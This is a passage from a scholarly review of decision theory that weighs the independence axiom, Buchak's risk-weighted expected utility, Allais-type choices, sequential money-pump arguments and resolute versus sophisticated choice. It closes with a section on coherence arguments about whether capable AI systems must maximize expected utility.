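The agent's preferences still respect stochastic dominance because r applies to the probability of doing *at least* as well as a given prize. A dominating lottery has a higher chance of reaching some prize and no lower chance of reaching any other, so no term in the formula shrinks, and at least one grows if r always increases. Squaring each prize's own probability would have been simpler, but an even chance of $100 or $101 would then be worth 25 + 25.25 = 50.25, and the agent would prefer a sure $100 even though the lottery never pays less.

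A recent theory of complexity has a similar problem. In the model of *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026), a lottery's value differs from its expected utility by an amount that depends only on the probabilities, provided the prizes are distinct. This too makes the agent respond to the lottery as a whole. But suppose this adjustment lowers the value of a coin toss and not that of a sure prize. However small the reduction, she will refuse to swap a sure $100 for a toss between $100 and a larger sum if the difference between the two sums is small enough.

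Buchak also keeps a good deal of separability. Suppose an agent's utility is proportional to money and r(½) = 1/3, so the worse outcome of a coin toss gets a weight of 2/3. The tosses below pay the first sum on heads and the second on tails.

| Option A | Value of A | Option B | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $150 | 56.7 | $0, $170 | 56.7 |
| $110, $150 | 123.3 | $100, $170 | 123.3 |
| $10, $50 | 23.3 | $0, $70 | 23.3 |
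| $110, $50 | 70 | $100, $70 | 80 |

In every row, A pays $10 more on heads and B pays $20 more on tails. When heads is the worse side, the agent is indifferent between A and B, whatever the other amounts are. In the last row, tails is the worse side, and the agent prefers B. Expected utility theory requires the same indifference in all four rows. Buchak requires consistency only among gambles that put the events in the same order from worst to best.

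She could add little to this requirement without returning to expected utility. For a family of models in which the probabilities are unknown, *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) proves that expected utility follows from two conditions together. The first is independence for acts that order the events alike. The second is that the state-by-state average of two acts is never better than both or worse than both. An agent with r(p) = p² violates the second condition. An act paying $100 on heads and one paying $100 on tails are each worth $25 to her, but their average pays a sure $50.

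### Why care about the worst case?

Buchak's argument starts with Alice and Bob, who would each rather have $50 than an even chance of $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. Alice's reason concerns the outcomes, while Bob's concerns a feature of the gamble as a whole, either its minimum or how widely its results are spread. Expected utility theory has to give Bob a utility function on which the second $50 is worth less, as if he were like Alice.

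That substitution has odd consequences at higher stakes. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about agents whose caution comes entirely from a concave utility function. If such an agent turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Bob avoids this if his utility is linear in money and r(½) = 0.45, because he then turns down the small bet but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,250.

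None of this shows that Bob is rational. Buchak thinks he is, because choosing means to one's ends takes more than knowing how good each end is and how likely each action is to achieve it. An agent who can achieve only some of her aims must also decide whether to secure something moderately good or keep the chance of something excellent. Two people could agree about every utility and probability and still decide differently. Buchak sees no more reason to think that rationality requires a single answer here than to think that it requires particular desires.

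Samuelson's own premise gives some support to an agent who judges a lottery as a whole. Because a lottery pays only one prize, she never receives the average, and a good result on tails cannot compensate her for a bad one on heads. She might reasonably respond by giving more weight to the bad result. A defender of expected utility can reply that although she must decide how to weigh the results, not every weighting is permissible. This is fair, but the defender then needs an argument for averaging, and the fact that the prizes exclude one another does not provide one.

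It is less clear that people who make Allais's choices reason as Bob does. The philosopher James Joyce attributes those choices to an irrational habit of giving too much weight to losses, measured from a status quo that shifts with the wording of the problem. Buchak points to a 2003 study by Adam Oliver that used health outcomes instead of money. Of 38 subjects, 14 made Allais-type choices, and seven of those explained both choices. Two gave reasons that fit Buchak's account, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's, and three mixed them. Seven people are too few to settle the matter, but Buchak needs only some people to have the reasons she defends as rational.

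### Ahmed's case for dominance by events

Ahmed defends the principle behind Samuelson's argument. Suppose X and Y in Samuelson's coin toss are lottery tickets, and the agent prefers X. Ahmed finds it completely obvious that she should still choose X if tails would bring her Z whichever ticket she chose, yet REU theory permits her to choose Y. He concludes that rational agents obey dominance by events: if one option is at least as good as another given each of several exclusive events, and better given one of them, then it is better overall.

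Buchak accepts only dominance by states, where each state settles exactly what the agent receives. She objects to the broader principle because the lottery that looks better given an event can pay less in some of the states that make up that event. In the Allais case, with the prizes spread over 100 tickets, lottery 2 may look better given that the agent's ticket is one of the 11 on which the lotteries differ. But on one of those 11 tickets, lottery 2 pays nothing and lottery 1 pays $1 million.

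Ahmed answers by supposing that the agent could learn, before choosing, whether her ticket is one of the 11. If it is, lottery 2 gives her a 10/11 chance of $5 million. With the utilities and risk function used above, this is worth about 1.65, so she prefers it to a sure $1 million. If her ticket is one of the other 89, both lotteries pay $1 million, and adding a dollar to lottery 2 on those tickets is enough to make her prefer it there too. So she would choose lottery 2 whatever she learned, but without the information she chooses lottery 1.

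Buchak replies that true information can mislead. If the agent holds the one losing ticket, learning that it is among the 11 raises her confidence of winning $5 million from 10% to 91%, and she will act on that confidence. Someone who cares most about bad outcomes may judge the information not worth this risk. Ahmed objects that the agent knows in advance that she will be glad of the information whichever way it turns out, and he calls the change of mind entirely irrational. Buchak's answer explains why the agent fears the information beforehand, but it leaves her with two conflicting judgements about its worth and no way to tell which is correct. This is a real weakness in Buchak's position, but it would refute her only if a ranking that holds within each exclusive event had to hold overall, and that principle is what is in dispute.

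### Pettigrew's two challenges

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that Buchak's agents maximize expected utility if each outcome is defined to include the gamble it belongs to. He assigns each outcome a new utility, u*, which is its contribution to the gamble's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) divided by its probability. The expected value of u* therefore equals the REU. He groups outcomes with equal utility before calculating u*, which avoids an inconsistency that Buchak found in an earlier version of the idea.

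Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, accepts that the construction is consistent but denies that u* measures anything the agent cares about. For a gamble with utilities 3, 5 and 6, probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and r(p) = p², adding the same constant to every utility does not affect the agent's preferences but changes the order of the u* values.

| Original utilities | u* of worst outcome | u* of middle outcome | u* of best outcome |
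|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The best outcome comes last, second or first, depending on an arbitrary choice of zero. Pettigrew could stipulate a zero, but the agent's preferences would give him no basis for choosing it. His construction shows that the expected utility formula can reproduce Buchak's rankings, which is a much weaker result than showing that her agents value outcomes as the formula implies.

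In his other challenge, Pettigrew treats the value of an act as an estimate of how well it will turn out. An expected utility maximizer assigns a value of 50 to each of three options: a bet that pays 100 units of utility if a coin lands heads, a bet that pays 100 if it lands tails, and a sure 50. An agent with r(p) = p² values the bets at 25 each and the sure thing at 50. If we measure error as the squared difference between each estimate and the actual result, the expected utility maximizer's errors add up to 5,000 and the other agent's to 6,250, however the coin lands.

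Buchak points out that the agent does not choose anything worse as a result, since she takes the sure 50, which neither bet dominates. The agent also considers some errors more serious than others, because it matters more to her to be right about bad results than about good ones. Buchak further argues that the value of an act serves to rank the options as means to the agent's ends, and is not an estimate. She admits that this reply has a drawback, because an REU maximizer cannot see herself as simply trying to predict, as accurately as possible, how well each act will turn out.

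### Simplifying a decision

Expected utility theory has a practical advantage that Buchak's theory partly loses. Briggs (2015) observes in *Risk and Rationality*, another review of the book, that REU theory makes it hard to give an uncertain prospect a value that can be reused in other decisions. Briggs's example is a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping, which may contain an unwelcome additive. Depending on the topping, buying the yogurt is worth −50, −45 or −30 if it is cursed and 10, 15 or 30 if it is not. An expected utility maximizer can calculate one average value for the cursed yogurt and another for the uncursed yogurt, and then ignore the details of the topping.

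Buchak answers that her agents can simplify too, provided that the parts they divide the problem into do not overlap in value. Every cursed result is worse than every uncursed one, so the agent can replace the cursed results with a single sure amount she considers equally good, and keep that amount fixed while she reconsiders the toppings. She could not start by dividing the problem into "topping" and "no topping", because each contains both good and bad results. Buchak suggests that people sensibly think this way, because the curse matters most. The reply suits the yogurt better than a decision such as choosing a career, where almost any division puts good and bad results on both sides.

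This limitation also threatens Buchak's treatment of Allais. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that her theory applies only to fully specified outcomes, and that it has difficulty accommodating Allais's preferences over these. A million dollars is itself a gamble over the lives one might lead with it. In calculations that Buchak reports, they replaced the utilities 0, 1 and 2 with bell curves centred on those numbers. With a spread of 0.2 or more, no risk function that is a power of p yields Allais's choices. With a spread of 0.1, the exponent has to lie between 2.05 and 2.9, which rules out p², and the agent must be almost certain that the million will improve her life.

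Buchak replied that the curves should be lopsided, because wealth makes the worst lives much rarer but still possible. With suitably lopsided curves and a smaller gap between $1 million and $5 million, p² works again at spreads of up to 0.17. She also argued that people take Allais's problem at face value, treating the sums as final outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg find technical and philosophical problems in both replies. If they are right, real choices about money will support the reasoning about minimums less than Buchak hoped, but that reasoning remains intelligible wherever outcomes are final.

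### The kidney again

Bradley and Stefánsson point out that REU theory, like expected utility theory, cannot represent the preference of Diamond's doctor, who values tossing a coin for the kidney above giving it to either Ann or Bob. If it is equally good for Ann or Bob to receive the kidney, each outcome has the same utility k, and the toss is worth k + r(½)(k − k) = k, however much weight the agent gives to the worst case. In general, the REU of a gamble never exceeds the utility of its best outcome.

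A defender of Buchak can say that fairness is not an attitude to risk, include the unfairness in the description of the outcome, as Broome does, and use the risk function to explain the Allais preferences. This position is coherent, but it relies on redescription for one of the two classic counterexamples after Buchak rejected it for the other. Bradley and Stefánsson can treat both cases the same way by letting the value of an outcome depend on what might have happened instead. But they have to give up the assumption, which Buchak shares with Samuelson, that a prize is worth the same whatever else the agent might have received.

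## Must a capable agent obey independence to avoid sure losses?

Samuelson's argument persuades people who already think that a prize nobody receives cannot matter. Repeating it gives Allais or Buchak no reason to change their minds, so defenders of independence looked for a bad consequence of violating it that critics would have to recognize by their own standards. Savage had tried this on Samuelson in 1950 with his book-making argument. Later defenders used sequences of choices to argue that an agent who violates independence will sometimes pay for something she could have had for nothing.

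### The Allais lotteries in sequence

Howard Raiffa reformulated Allais's problem in the 1960s, and *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) generalizes his argument. In Raiffa's version, someone prefers lottery 1 to 2 and lottery 4 to 3, as Allais did. She tosses a fair coin and chooses between lotteries 1 and 2 if it lands heads, or between 4 and 3 if it lands tails. In either case, the lottery she prefers costs a cent and the other is free. A cent is too little to change her mind, so she pays it however the coin lands.

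| Plan | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 on heads, 4 on tails (costs a cent) | ½ × 0.10 = 0.05 | ½ × 1 = 0.50 | ½ × 0.90 = 0.45 |
| Lottery 2 on heads, 3 on tails (free) | ½ × 0.10 = 0.05 | ½ × 0.89 + ½ × 0.11 = 0.50 | ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.89 = 0.45 |

The two plans give the same chances of the same prizes, so she has paid a cent for nothing. Buchak's agent with r(p) = p² would agree, since before the toss she values either plan at 0.55² + 0.05² = 0.305, ignoring the cent.

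But the free plan does worse in some states. If the coin lands heads and the agent holds the losing ticket, the free plan pays nothing and the other plan pays $1 million. The plans are equivalent only in their overall probabilities, so the argument relies on reduction, as Samuelson's did. Someone who rejects reduction could resist the argument on this ground, but Buchak cannot, because she accepts stochastic dominance.

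Gustafsson's argument has four premises:

- If an agent prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after some small worsening of all its prizes.
- One lottery is better than another if their prizes can be paired off, with equal probabilities, so that the first lottery has the better prize in every pair.
- A rational agent does not follow a plan if she prefers what another available plan offers.
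- Rational preferences never force an agent to break a requirement of rationality, in any possible situation.

Together they rule out Allais's choices but are not enough to derive expected utility theory. Gustafsson distinguishes several versions of independence, and the stronger ones need more premises.

| Condition | Premises needed | Enough for expected utility theory? |
|---|---|---|
| If X is preferred to Y, mixing both with Z never makes the Y mixture preferred | The last two | No |
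| Changing the part that two lotteries share never reverses the preference between them | All four | No |
| If X is preferred to Y, the X mixture is preferred to the Y mixture (the independence axiom) | All four with a stronger dominance principle, plus transitivity and completeness | Yes, with continuity |

The weaker conditions rule out reversing a preference but allow it to become indifference. Gustafsson shows the difference with a deliberately implausible theory in which prizes are good, neutral or "cancelling". A lottery's value is its chance of a good prize minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that is negative. An agent who follows it prefers a good prize to a neutral one. But if she mixes each half and half with a cancelling prize, both mixtures are worth zero, so she is indifferent between them. She satisfies the two weaker conditions but violates independence.

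A further difficulty is completeness, the requirement that an agent can rank every pair of lotteries. Gustafsson thinks arguments of this kind cannot establish it. The sequential argument is therefore more effective against Allais's choices than as a proof that rational agents maximize expected utility.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1988. It combines two requirements. Dynamic consistency requires an agent to carry out the plan she judged best at the start. Decision-tree consequentialism requires her choice at any point to depend only on what can still happen from there.

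Suppose an agent prefers X to Y. She will toss a coin, get Z if it lands tails, and choose between X and Y if it lands heads. After heads, only X and Y are still possible, so by decision-tree consequentialism she chooses X. By dynamic consistency, she must already have preferred the plan of choosing X before the toss. She must therefore have preferred an even chance of X or Z to an even chance of Y or Z. The same reasoning works for any other probability, so the two principles together imply the independence axiom.

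Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, calls decision-tree consequentialism "consistency in continuation subtrees". He keeps "consequentialism" for the requirement that the shape of a tree makes no difference if the same results are attainable. He also assumes that the agent has a policy for every possible finite tree. From these axioms he derives a complete and transitive ordering that obeys independence, but he also needs continuity to derive expected utility. Without continuity, an agent could rank lotteries by their chance of the best prize and use the chance of the second-best prize only to break ties. Her preferences would obey independence, but no utility function would represent them.

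Decision-tree consequentialism is the exclusivity argument applied to choices made over time. Samuelson's agent compares X and Y before the toss, whereas in Hammond's tree the agent compares them after the coin has landed, when Z is no longer possible. This deals with Allais's reply in Paris that an agent has to choose before the draw, but not with the case of Diamond's doctor, who still cares after the toss whether Bob could have won the kidney.

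Hammond calls the requirement "almost tautological" because an agent who has reached a point in the decision tree faces only what lies ahead. If an earlier resolution or a past unfairness matters, Hammond would include it in the consequences. This again redescribes the outcomes, and he accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if anything may count as a consequence. He would rather people argued about what should count.

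### Risks already borne

Machina replied to Hammond in 1989 by rejecting decision-tree consequentialism. He wrote that an agent with the kind of preferences he defended feels that a risk she has run is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. His example of a mother who would rather toss a coin than choose which of her children, Abbie or Ben, gets a treat shows why this is reasonable. If the coin favoured Abbie and the mother looked only ahead, she would want to toss again, and would keep tossing forever. Instead, she gives Abbie the treat because Ben has already had his chance.

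The reply has an awkward consequence when applied to money. Suppose two people with identical Allais preferences each hold one of the 11 tickets on which the lotteries differ, and must choose between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The one who would have received $1 million on the other 89 tickets takes the sure sum, while the one who would have received nothing on them gambles. Their options and tastes are the same, so they choose differently only because of a risk that has already passed. This is harder to accept than the mother's refusal to toss again, because nobody here has a claim to a fair chance.

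Hill (2020) argues that theorists have stated dynamic consistency wrongly for cases where the agent does not know the probabilities, and that a better statement of it is compatible with violations of expected utility.

### Resolute and sophisticated choice

Other replies concern how an agent should act when she expects her preferences to change. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, illustrates them with Hammond's example of someone considering an addictive drug. She would most like to take it for a while and then stop, and she would rather abstain than become an addict. But once addicted, she will prefer to continue.

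A myopic agent ignores the coming change, takes the drug and becomes an addict. A sophisticated agent foresees that she would not stop, so she abstains. A resolute agent plans to take the drug and then stop, and follows the plan. Edward McClennen developed resolute choice in 1990 as a way to violate independence without loss. In Raiffa's tree, a resolute agent compares whole plans before the coin toss and sees that the free plan is as good as the one that costs a cent, so she doesn't pay the cent.

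However, the resolute agent sometimes has to choose an option she disprefers at the time. As the philosopher Elliott Thornley summarizes it, Gustafsson's argument against this is that she either acts against her preferences when she carries out the plan, which seems irrational, or changes her preferences to fit the plan, and so no longer has the preferences she set out to defend.

Sophisticated choice avoids that difficulty, since the agent always does what she prefers at the time. It also defeats the simplest money pumps, which charge an agent for changing her plan and then for changing it back. If she foresees the second payment, she will refuse the first. But sophisticated choosers can still be exploited, and the agent with r(p) = p² shows why. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, originally concluded from the failure of the simplest pumps that such choosers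 are immune.

She holds a ticket that pays $1 million if it is one of the 89. If it is one of the 11, she will learn this and then choose between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. By Ahmed's argument, she will then prefer the gamble. She foresees this, so she regards her position as lottery 2, which has a utility of 0.9901 for her, compared with 1 for the sure $1 million. If someone offers to bind her to the sure $1 million in advance, she will accept for a small enough fee. If her utility is proportional to money up to $1 million, she will pay almost $9,900.

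She then has $1 million minus the fee for certain. She could have had the full $1 million for certain by refusing the offer and taking the sure sum whenever she had the choice. She is worse off whichever ticket is drawn, so this loss, unlike the one in Raiffa's tree, does not depend on reduction.

An agent avoids this trap if she would prefer the sure $1 million to the gamble once she knew her ticket was one of the 11, but she then falls into another. With lotteries 3 and 4, she foresees that she will take the sure sum and so end up with lottery 3, and she pays to bind herself to lottery 4. *Risk* describes a similar fix for money pumps against agents who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A series of trades fails to exploit such an agent if she looks ahead, but she will pay a penny at the outset to secure an option she could have reached for free.

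Thornley made this objection in a comment on the post. On the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if she knows what choices she will face and still pays for something she could have kept for free. The author accepted the correction and added a note that sophisticated choice "is really exploitable". Another commenter described a scheme for taking unlimited money from a sophisticated agent. It works only if she keeps wrongly believing that each offer is the last, and an expected utility maximizer with the same false beliefs would lose money too.

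Ahmed's exchange with Buchak showed that her agents may also avoid free information. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that every violation of independence leads to situations where the agent avoids free information.

### What counts as a loss by the agent's own standards?

Teddy Seidenfeld defends the sophisticated agent by arguing that the better course, a free and certain $1 million, was never open to her because she knew she would take the gamble. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) replies that this course was closed only because she insists on following her preferences at each point, and asks whether rationality requires this.

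The paper's answer depends on the agent's ends. If she values certain lotteries for their own sake, the sophisticated agent is doing the best she can by the preferences she has at each moment, and no one has shown that she is irrational. But if attitudes to lotteries are beyond criticism, even dominance is hard to defend, because someone might want certainty so much that she prefers a safe option to one that pays more in every state.

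If instead only outcomes matter to her, and lotteries are means of getting them, then paying to end up with less in every state is plainly a mistake. But she then has some rational freedom in choosing between lotteries. In the paper's example, the Cookie Monster cares only about how many cookies it eats, and must decide whether to give up 40 cookies for an even chance of 100. Either choice seems reasonable. If so, the agent who prefers the gamble when she learns that her ticket is one of the 11 can reasonably take the sure $1 million instead. She avoids the loss by going against one preference at the right moment, without having to adopt preferences that obey independence.

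This is a better answer to Gustafsson's dilemma than McClennen's own, because it explains why acting against a preference need not be irrational. It works only if the preference between the two options has no authority of its own. A defender of independence can ask what a preference is for if the agent may ignore it whenever following it would lead to a loss. The paper does not fully explain when she may do so, but the defender also needs an argument, because the sure loss does not show which of her choices was the mistake.

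### Coherence arguments about AI

In discussions of AI, people use the sequential argument to predict that a highly capable system will maximize expected utility. They reason that such a system will not accept avoidable losses, and that agents who violate the axioms of expected utility theory do accept them. Decision theorists call this a coherence argument. *On The Independence Axiom* observes that Eliezer Yudkowsky treats expected utility maximization almost as an axiom in his essays, and that much work on aligning AI systems with human aims assumes that sufficiently rational agents behave this way.

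Gustafsson's fourth premise concerns every possible situation, which is appropriate for judging whether a set of preferences is rational. But predicting what an AI system will be like requires knowing which situations it will meet. A system with Allais preferences loses money only if someone offers it the right sequence of choices, and it could learn to handle such sequences resolutely without changing its preferences.

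Steven Byrnes asked in the comments whether, in a free market of smart AI agents, those that obey independence would come to control more resources. One reply was that the answer depends on the measure. Agents that maximize average resources across possible futures will do well on that measure almost by definition, but another measure would favour agents that pursue something else. Another suggestion was to ask in what share of possible worlds the most powerful agents satisfy the axiom. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence about that share.

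The post's main argument is that Hammond's theorem derives independence from dynamic consistency and decision-tree consequentialism together, so an agent can drop decision-tree consequentialism and still follow her plans. The post quotes a 2022 comment by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who wrote that every argument for utility he knew assumes that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". This assumption is decision-tree consequentialism, which AI researchers had already questioned in developing updateless decision theory. In that theory, an agent chooses a policy for all possible observations and keeps to it whatever she observes.

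One objection to decision-tree consequentialism is unrelated to Allais. Suppose a driver finds a woman stranded in a desert and can predict what she will do. He will take her to town only if she will pay him $100 on arrival. Once in town she gains nothing by paying, so if she considers only what can still happen, she won't pay, and he leaves her behind. The same is true if she maximizes expected utility in this forward-looking way. Decision-tree consequentialism can therefore leave even agents who obey independence worse off, at least when others can predict them. One commenter concluded that an expected utility maximizer of this kind would choose to stop being one if it could.

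The post is less convincing in its main example, ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. On this approach, an investor should maximize the long-run growth rate of her wealth. Suppose she faces repeated bets with an even chance of gaining 50% of the stake or losing 40% of it. Staking everything increases her average wealth by 5% a round, but one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if she keeps staking everything, she will almost certainly end up with next to nothing. To maximize growth, she should stake a quarter of her wealth each time.

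The post presents this investor as violating independence and avoiding loss by sticking to her strategy. A commenter objected that an expected utility maximizer with logarithmic utility of wealth, who obeys independence, would stake the same amount. The author answered that the two differ when gains add to wealth instead of multiplying it, because ergodicity economics then recommends ignoring risk. The commenter replied that logarithmic utility also nearly ignores risk when bets are small, and that ignoring it when bets are large could ruin the investor. Another commenter noted that expected utility maximizers stick to their plans too. The post does not describe a point at which the investor keeps to her plan although looking only ahead would favour something else, which its argument requires.

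### Choosing whole policies

In a different criticism, one commenter doubted that updateless agents violate independence at all. Such an agent may seem to violate the axiom in a single choice, but it can still obey it when choosing between whole policies, because its utility function is defined over different things. Some of the history of updateless decision theory supports this. A commenter who helped develop it recalled that the original version still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, as a "temporary placeholder".

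Giving up decision-tree consequentialism removes the sequential argument for expected utility, though an agent can still maximize expected utility without it. An agent who ranks whole policies by Buchak's formula and follows the best one never ends up with a stochastically dominated policy, because the formula respects stochastic dominance. She also will not pay to bind herself, since she can rely on herself to carry out the policy.

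She does have to settle when her policy begins. One commenter complained that resolute choice needs a special moment at which the agent fixes her strategy, and in Raiffa's tree without the fees, the choice of moment changes what she does. If the agent with r(p) = p² plans before the coin toss, her best policy is to take lottery 1 on heads and lottery 3 on tails, which she values at 0.555² ≈ 0.308. Taking lottery 4 on tails instead would reduce this to 0.305. But if she plans just after the coin has landed tails, she prefers lottery 4. An expected utility maximizer makes the same choice on tails whether she plans before or after the toss.
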